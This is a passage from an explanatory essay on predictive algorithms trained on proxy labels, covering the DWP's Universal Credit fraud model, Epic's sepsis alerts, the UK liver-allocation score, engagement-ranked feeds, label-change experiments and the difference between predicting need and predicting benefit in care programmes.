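| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
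| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | Those reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats a result as good when flags and refusals rise or fall together. The model meets that standard for young people, couples and people with an illness, but not for claimants over 45 or non-UK nationals, whom it flags more often without a matching rise in refusals. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model.

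Testing for calibration would change which of these groups appear to have a grievance. A flagged request from a non-UK national led to refusal almost exactly as often as one from a UK national. For couples, a flag led to refusal only about a quarter as often as for single claimants, the largest gap in the table, yet the department recorded it as a success. Both tests use refusals as the true outcome, so the figure of 0.97 for nationality could be the same whether the model had found real fraud or caseworkers had wrongly refused foreign claimants whose papers were hard to verify.

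The department's caseworkers do not see the score, do not know that the model sent them a request, and also receive a random selection of requests that it rated low-risk, so they have no reason to distrust a request merely because the model flagged it. The random selection also shows what the model misses, whereas arrest records do not reveal undetected crimes. Flagged requests were refused 2.9 times as often as those in a random sample. But these safeguards do not correct mistakes that caseworkers would make regardless of the model.

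According to the National Audit Office, the department feeds review results back into the algorithm. This could create a loop like the one in Oakland, with more reviews of one group producing more recorded refusals in that group. Training on the random sample, with suitable weights, would limit the effect. The auditors also point out that a flagged claimant has to find extra evidence even when the caseworker approves the payment. The median delay was one day.

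Nobody has tested even the refusal rates for most legally protected groups. The department requires data on at least 70% of claimants before it compares groups, and too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions on characteristics such as ethnicity and disability. Age was the only protected characteristic it could check. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The article also reports that over three years caseworkers refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. The department did not say whether that exceeded the model's cost. A spokesperson replied that "real people always make the final call" and that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk.

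The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, accepted the department's assurances in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified material satisfied the authority's staff that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but it does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Other features can carry the same information as nationality, just as past bills carried information about race in the hospital algorithm that excluded it.

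The model was still in use in April 2026, and in July the department wrote to MPs assessing its effectiveness. In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic. The government's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to a caseworker who decides on payment, so the statement can be true while the model is still in use.

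By November the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and it again said that staff would make every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Those reviews exist to find and correct wrong payments, whatever the cause, so a label for whether a claim was inaccurate would be close to the true goal, although it is a poor label for fraud.

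### Testing a score against a forbidden outcome

Each of these audits depended on some extra record, such as victims' reports, hospital visits or a random sample. Coston proposes a test for cases where auditors have only proxies. It looks for evidence that a score predicts a permitted outcome, such as exam results, better than a forbidden one, such as race. Psychologists call this *discriminant validity*, which means that a measure should not capture what it is not meant to capture. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression. Coston's test cannot show that the score predicts the true goal.

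The test works on scores that predict yes-or-no outcomes, and has five steps:

1. Choose one or more permitted outcomes and a forbidden outcome.
2. Set aside some of the data and use them to convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately. The forbidden outcome thus gets the best predictions that the score can support.
3. On the remaining data, calculate each person's loss for every outcome.
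4. With one permitted outcome, subtract its loss from the forbidden outcome's loss for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, rank the losses for each person and test whether the forbidden outcome tends to rank worst.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, declare the score discriminant. Otherwise, declare the result inconclusive.

In symbols, the version with one permitted outcome starts from the assumption that

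E[loss for forbidden outcome − loss for permitted outcome] ≤ 0

and the score passes only if the data reject it. The burden of proof therefore falls on the score. Coston limits the chance of a false pass to 5%, with a stricter threshold when an auditor runs several tests. There is no such limit on false failures, and so a score that does not pass may be invalid or may simply have had too little data.

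Coston's first example uses records of US law students. A model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed with gender as the fourth outcome. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. The model did not pass with race, coded as White or non-White, as the fourth outcome. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second version, trained to hide race, did not pass either.

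The race result is weaker than it looks, because the test is biased towards lopsided outcomes. In these data 93% of students were White, while about half had first-year grades above the median. If the score were made of random numbers, the best possible predictions from it would give every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Random numbers would therefore fail the test for race, although they contain no information about it. The separate conversion in step 2 is meant to prevent distortions from base rates, but it does not remove this one.

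Other figures in the paper, including the AUC, do support concern about the original model. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. It does not depend on how common the outcome is, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender. The case against the version trained to hide race is much less clear, since its predictions correlated less with race than with any of the three permitted outcomes. A fairer comparison would measure how much the score improves on guessing the average for each outcome.

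The second example is COMPAS, with rearrest within two years as the permitted outcome. Coston tested it against being under 25 and against being Black, and it failed both tests. It narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, while the p-value for age was close to 1. Under-25s were a clear minority of the defendants, so the base-rate problem probably affects the age result too. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. COMPAS scores therefore separate young defendants from older ones about as well as they separate rearrested defendants from the rest. This alone does not show that the scores are invalid, because young people may reoffend more.

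Coston stresses that passing the test would have proved little in this setting. A score can predict rearrest better than it predicts race even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime. The data also leave out defendants whom judges kept in jail, because they had no chance to reoffend, but courts use the scores to decide about them too. The hospital algorithm would probably have passed the test even with the test's base-rate problem fixed, because it predicted spending well and race hardly at all.

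## Wrong targets in sepsis alerts, liver allocation and social media feeds

The audits described so far mostly compared racial groups, but a wrong label can harm people of any race. A widely used sepsis alarm rarely caught cases that hospital staff had not already noticed. The UK's liver-allocation score does not count most of the extra years that a transplant would give a young patient. Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile political posts that users did not prefer to the posts in a chronological feed.

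### A sepsis alarm trained on doctors' actions

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of death. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn staff about patients who were likely to develop sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, which it updates several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

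Epic's sepsis tool was meant to find sepsis before staff recognised it, but its label depended on staff recognising it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labelled cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, and clinicians miss some cases.

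Suppose a patient's organs begin to fail at midnight and a doctor orders antibiotics at 6 a.m. This label puts the onset at 6 a.m., so a score that rises at 5:30 looks like an early warning, although it came five and a half hours after the organs began to fail. If nobody recognises the sepsis and the hospital never bills for it, the training data label the patient as free of sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

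Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria or by diagnosis codes accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ failure. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

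At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. An early warning is useful mainly for cases that staff do not already treat in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all the sepsis cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's own analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong.

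*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reported a pooled AUC of 0.65 across three studies, so Michigan was not an outlier. Results varied widely between hospitals.

A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), then tested how far the model depended on what doctors had already done. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they recalculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

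| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, when a warning is no longer useful. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study, so an alert at that stage carried almost no information. This row matters most in practice because in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

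Part of the drop occurs because hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. To allow for this, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the Epic model's fall may therefore reflect earlier records that contain less information. The rest is consistent with a model that relied on clinicians' suspicions.

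Neither Michigan study measured whether the alerts helped patients. Epic responded to the 2024 paper by saying that other organisations had found benefits in practice, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Epic (2021) had earlier publicised a study in which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the alerts, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. The alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. An alert can help even if it finds no new cases, because it may speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering.

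Epic released a second version in August 2022 with a new label. The company told Becker's (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. Hospitals can also retrain this version on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

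The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they measured the second version against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90.

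If the original problem was data error, a better measurement of sepsis should lead to this kind of improvement. But Epic changed the type of model and introduced local retraining at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label. The researchers also judged both versions against Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train only the second version.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, addressed the last problem by testing the second version against three definitions. They ran it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used for US quality reporting and 0.85 for the one used for national surveillance. In the same set of visits, the sepsis rates under these definitions were 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%, respectively.

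Many easy cases raise those AUCs. About two-thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

False alarms remain common. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a version that the hospitals had not retrained. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by its highest score, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as clinicians see them. In the hourly evaluation, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

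The new label is still a proxy. When Sepsis-3 is computed from records, a patient usually counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order both a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated case still does not count. The recorded onset may also come too late to guide treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

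The original label was worst for patients with sepsis that staff had missed, because they needed the warning and the model did little to help them. Staff also lost time to false alarms. Clinicians could change their behaviour in response to a score, though patients hardly could. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders make the patient more likely to be recorded as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second version arrived, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

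### Five years of survival after a liver transplant

The UK's liver-allocation score uses survival as its outcome, which hospitals can record accurately and which doesn't depend on anyone noticing an illness. Its developers also tried to predict benefit rather than need, as many critics of the spending-based hospital algorithm recommend. The problem was how much survival time they counted.

Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has matched many donated livers to adults on a national waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. It expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the list. For most patients, the order of offers depends on the Transplant Benefit Score, which the organisation defines as estimated five-year survival after a transplant from a specific donor, minus estimated five-year survival on the list.

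In effect the score compares how much of the next five years a patient would live through in each case:

score = E[min(years alive with this liver, 5)] − E[min(years alive without a transplant, 5)]

Here E again means the average and min means the smaller of two numbers, so any year after the fifth adds nothing. To illustrate the effect with simple arithmetic, suppose that doctors know exactly how long two invented patients would live.

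| | Patient C, aged 28 | Patient D, aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive without a transplant | 3 | 1.5 |
| Years alive with a transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Full gain in years | 32 | 12.5 |
| Gain counted by the score | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 |

D gets the liver, although C would gain 19.5 more years from it. If C would also die in 18 months without a transplant, both would score 3.5, and C's much longer life after a transplant would still not count.

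The same thing happens with real predictions, which are less certain. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues note that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant. Most groups can therefore expect to live through about 4.5 of the five years. If the first term is always close to 4.5, the second term determines the ranking, and the score mainly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant. Officials had adopted the score partly to move beyond ranking patients that way.

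There is a reasonable case for giving D the first liver, because C can wait up to three years and may receive another, whereas D will probably die without this one. The formula omits the chance of a later transplant, but its short horizon happens to favour patients who cannot wait, which serves the scheme's second goal. Deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018, and death rates became more equal across age groups. However, matching also changed from regional to national at the same time, so comparing the years before and after cannot show how much the score contributed.

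This defence is weaker for young people who are already very ill, or who stay on the list for years while older and sicker patients join it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, includes the account of a person who waited more than three years and became too ill to work. The organisations asked for the offering scheme to take quality of life into account. Lengthening the horizon would not achieve this.

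The age pattern comes partly from the cap and partly from the survival estimates, which include age as a factor. The charities quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score gives older patients a higher predicted benefit than many younger people with severe liver disease, even when the older patients' disease is too mild to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list. A longer horizon would raise younger patients' scores but not correct any error in how the model relates age to survival on the list.

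In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned officials about the cap, arguing that counting only five years would understate what younger patients had to gain. The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods, so the available records shaped the target, as they had for CarCorp's credit scores.

The problem became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned by accident that the score existed. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes.

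That reply disproves Trivedi's claim as he worded it, but judging whether young patients had a fair chance would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed cites a BBC report that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. That figure is also inconclusive, because waiting times depend on blood group, body size and the type of disease as well as age.

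A separate fault affected people with liver cancer. The model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. During the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, which may explain the odd prediction. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022.

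The two faults need different repairs. Better estimates can correct a wrong prediction about cancer, as the data-error reading would suggest. But the 2022 update did not fix the problem for younger patients, because even perfect estimates of five-year survival leave out what happens after year five. This strongly supports the misspecification reading. The bias reading also applies, because younger patients as a group can complain of unequal treatment. The harm did not depend on anyone gaming the score, since patients could not change their age in response to it.

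NHS Blood and Transplant has since held a formal review, and its committee has issued recommendations. PSC Support, which represents people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, strongly agreed that the scheme needs to change. In a paper written after October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant said its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes that the review required, so the reform was unfinished at the start of 2026.

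### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies, like the video site described earlier, have no direct record of what their users value. To rank a feed by engagement, a company predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

P stands for a predicted probability, and the company chooses the weights w. The labels are the recorded likes, comments and shares. They are usually accurate records of what people did, so correcting errors in them would not change much. This is why the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses click prediction as an example of a misspecified objective.

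Facebook changed the weights in its News Feed in 2018, hoping to serve its users' interests better. In January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. The company cited research suggesting that people's well-being improved when they used social media to connect with others. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that engineers had given a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with further adjustments for how closely the people were connected.

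With such weights, a hypothetical family photo with a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.7 points. A provocative political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a long comment, often an angry one, would score 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.25 points. The political post would rank higher because a long comment counts for 30 points whether it is angry or friendly.

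Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the new ranking had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook later reduced some of the ranking weights and by 2020 had cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero. It denied that a ranking change was the source of society's divisions.

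Unlike in the hospital and transplant cases, the people whose work Facebook scored could respond to the scores, and they had a strong reason to do so. Goodhart's law therefore applies in its usual form. Posts that provoked comments ranked higher, and parties then wrote more of them. But the evidence is mainly internal analyses and the parties' own accounts. It doesn't include comparable users or parties unaffected by the change, so it cannot show how much of the increase in hostility Facebook caused.

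*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) directly compared two versions of Twitter users' feeds, one using Twitter's engagement ranking and the other listing the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited about 800 US users and collected tweets from both versions of each person's feed. Participants answered questions about the tweets, including what emotions each expressed, how it made them feel about their political opponents and whether they wanted to see it. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results afterwards.

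In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users also said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all subjects, but did not prefer its political tweets to the chronological ones, so engagement was a poor proxy for what they wanted to see about politics.

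One possible reason is that the code Twitter published a few weeks later gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to posts that annoy them. Twitter also subtracted points for predicted complaints and reports, but these are much rarer than replies.

The team then re-ranked the collected tweets by users' stated preferences. The resulting feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility, but potentially more content that supported users' existing views. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, at least for anyone who also wants users to see opposing opinions. The team used answers that participants had already given, whereas a company would have to predict them for billions of posts. The tweets had also already been written, so their authors could not adapt to the new ranking the way the political parties adapted on Facebook.

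The audit measured reactions to individual tweets at one time, so it cannot show how months of exposure affect people's opinions. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied longer exposure in a larger experiment with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They randomly moved some consenting users on each platform to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no significant change in political polarisation.

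These results suggest that engagement ranking can increase the hostility people see without measurably changing their politics within a few months. The experiment could not rule out slower effects. It also could not rule out effects on what politicians and publishers choose to post, because they were still writing for an audience that mostly had the engagement-ranked feed.

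## Experiments and field studies that change the target

Epic changed its sepsis label together with other parts of the model, so the effect of the label alone is unknown. Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the effect of a label change in the hospital data from their audit by keeping the patients, input features and training method the same. Their results show who would get a place in the care programme under a different label, but not whether those people would benefit more from it. Studies of care programmes have tested that separately.

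### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on a random two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. Like the commercial algorithm, the models did not use race as a feature. One model predicted each patient's total costs for the year. Another predicted avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

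The practical reason for separating avoidable costs from the total was that total cost combines spending a care-management programme aims to prevent with spending it deliberately adds. These programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put patients in hospital, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home.

The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3% of each model's scores accounted for.

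| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label affected the racial make-up of the top group much more than it affected accuracy. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the group's Black share, while the share of all costs that the group accounted for fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. That loss matters much more to a hospital that wants to find its most expensive patients than to one that wants to prevent crises, because the two models captured almost the same share of avoidable costs. The avoidable-cost model did better than the total-cost model on both avoidable costs and illness, so total cost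 was the best of the three labels only for predicting total cost.

The researchers' total-cost model also differed from the commercial algorithm because they fitted it to this hospital's patients instead of national data. Its highest-scoring group was 14.1% Black, against 17.7% for the commercial score. The two figures come from different subsets of the data, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that retraining on local data would have helped without changing the label.

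Even the chronic-conditions model fell well short of the 46.5% Black share in the audit's simulation, mainly because that simulation let only Black patients gain places. Suppose a spending score gives 82 of a hospital's 100 places to White patients and 18 to Black patients, and 30 of those White patients have only two chronic conditions. Another 30 Black and 60 White patients, with five conditions each, fall below the cut-off. The simulation would give the 30 healthier White patients' places to the 30 Black patients, for a Black share of 48%. A hospital that chose by illness alone would have no reason to prefer any of the 90, and if it picked 30 at random, about 10 would be Black, for a share of 28%.

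Unlike the simulation, a model also has to predict illness from the previous year's claims. Some very sick patients have few claims, and a new label does not add the missing information.

### The manufacturer's combined index

Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the algorithm's manufacturer tested replacing future cost with an index that combined a health prediction with a cost prediction, while keeping the same sample, features and training process. In the company's national dataset, the new index cut Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at the same scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

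This is good evidence that changing only the label can remove most of a racial gap in a commercial system. However, the test favours the index because it measured health, which the developers had partly built the index to predict. Laboratory results would have been a more independent check. The 84% also refers to the health gap at a given score, not to how many more Black patients a hospital would enrol.

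The 2019 paper reports an experiment on past data and does not document any deployment. It describes an unpaid collaboration to develop a better predictor of health for a future version of the product. Optum may have used the predictor somewhere, but it was still selling predictions of future cost in 2024.

### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

Both of those experiments replaced one administrative record with another. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) instead used patients' own reports of pain. They studied knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down. Radiologists usually rate its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations.

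Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. Many researchers had therefore looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the grade might also miss physical damage that causes pain. An algorithm trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would then miss it too.

Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 images from 2,877 people to predict a patient's pain score from the X-ray alone. They tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295 people. Pain is subjective, and stress can make it worse, but with only the image as input, the network could learn only the part of pain related to something visible in the X-ray.

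In the test data, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients. Among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. When the researchers adjusted for the network's prediction instead, the gap shrank to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. The prediction also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%).

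The researchers tested whether the network was simply inferring race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. It predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did even within racial groups, so inferring race could not fully explain its advantage. Nor did the advantage come only from using a finer scale, because it remained when the researchers converted the network's predictions into five levels to match the radiologists' scale.

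The training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. When they used diverse training sets of the same size, it explained 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average.

The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. Under a simulated rule that required severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when severe damage was defined by radiologists' grades, compared with 22% when it was defined by the network's predictions. The researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

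The study isolates the label less cleanly than the hospital experiment does, because it mainly compares a neural network with human graders. Some of the improvement may come from the network using details that a radiologist's grade leaves out. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not identify which image features it relied on.

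*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* cites this study as an example for developers and advises them to predict deaths, reported pain and similar outcomes instead of only matching clinicians' judgements. Its claim that the model "eliminated" racial disparities in X-ray assessment overstates the result, because more than half of the racial gap in pain remained after the researchers adjusted for the model's prediction.

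### Choosing a label before training the model

Both teams could tell that their new label was better because they had other information about patients' health. A developer with several possible labels may want to choose between them before collecting more data or building a full model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a method for this called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. To choose a label, a developer follows these steps:

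1. Take a small sample with equal numbers of Black and White patients.
2. Use each possible label in turn to divide the sample into high-risk and low-risk patients.
3. Within each risk category, train an autoencoder on increasingly large samples of each racial group, and record how quickly its error falls.
4. Convert each curve into one number, which is higher when the group's records are harder to learn.
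5. Choose the label for which this number differs least between the groups.

The researchers applied the method to the three labels from the hospital study, using data on 1,024 patients. Among patients classed as high-risk by total costs, the scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, which means that one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so AEquity selected the label favoured in the 2019 study. Among low-risk patients, the differences were significant under all three labels but smallest under chronic conditions.

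This shows that a small sample can reveal a problem with a label. But the researchers already knew which answer to expect, and the method tests whether the high-risk patients in two groups are about equally hard to learn to identify, not how close the label is to the true goal. A label could pass because it picks out the wrong patients in both groups, and a good label could fail if the groups have different illnesses.

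In the study's example of predicting deaths in a US health survey, AEquity favoured deaths within five years over deaths within one year as the label, because Black and White participants differed less on the longer measure. But a programme for people in their last year of life cannot switch to five-year mortality just because the groups differ less on it. Once someone has decided what purpose the label should serve, AEquity may help a developer choose between labels that serve it.

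### Need and benefit

For care management, even a perfect measure of need might be the wrong target. A hospital offers the programme to improve patients' health, so it should care about how much each patient would gain. Ranking patients by need also ranks them by benefit only if the neediest patients gain most, which health systems assume they do.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain when a prediction is enough to make a decision. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know how likely it is to rain. Someone who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance would cause rain. If X is the decision, Y is the outcome and π is the payoff, the effect of the decision on the payoff is

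dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which may depend on the outcome, as an umbrella's value depends on rain. The rest is the value of changing the outcome. An umbrella does not change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. A rain dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on its effect on the rain, ∂Y/∂X.

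A care programme is mostly like the rain dance, since its purpose is to change what happens to the patient. If the aim is to prevent emergency visits, then

predicted benefit = P(visit without the programme) − P(visit with the programme)

A risk score estimates only the first probability. In an invented example, patient E has advanced cancer and a specialist team that already coordinates all of E's care. Patient F has just started insulin, and F's insurer has refused to pay for a prescription.

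| | Patient E | Patient F |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an emergency visit without the programme | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of an emergency visit with the programme | 78% | 20% |
| Predicted benefit | 2 points | 20 points |

A hospital that ranks by risk chooses E, although the programme would help F ten times as much. For some treatments, high risk implies low benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite hip and knee replacements, which take months to recover from. Of the 98,090 older Americans in their sample who had one of these operations, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later, too soon to gain much from it.

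Benefit is harder to predict than need because no record contains it. A hospital can observe what happens to a patient with the programme or without it, but never both. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from similar patients, and the estimate is most reliable when patients were assigned to the programme at random.

### A randomised trial among frequent hospital patients

The Camden Coalition, a health organisation in New Jersey, became nationally known for helping people who were in hospital unusually often. Its nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients at home after discharge, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to this programme or to usual care. All had chronic illnesses and were in hospital for at least the second time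 in six months. Most also had social problems or mental illness.

The programme made no detectable difference to how many patients returned to hospital within 180 days. The readmission rate was 62.3% in the programme and 61.7% under usual care. The adjusted 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 6 percentage points to an increase of nearly 8. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits, so the result was not due to a lack of contact. But staff met both of their targets, a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, for only 28% of patients.

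The share of the programme's patients who went into hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined than in the six months before, but it fell by a similar amount among patients who received usual care. People who have just had a very bad few months tend to improve with or without help, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Without a control group, a programme that chooses patients at their worst can therefore look very effective when it has no effect.

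The trial shows that great need does not guarantee benefit. It did not compare patients with greater and lesser need, so it cannot show who would have gained more. Earlier trials of similar programmes had reduced readmissions, mostly among patients who had used hospitals about half as much as those in this trial. Those patients were also older and had simpler problems, and the programmes differed, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

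Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, looked for patients in the trial who had benefited. They built a model that used only data recorded before random assignment to predict which patients would participate actively. They applied it to both halves of the trial to compare likely participants in the programme with similar patients under usual care.

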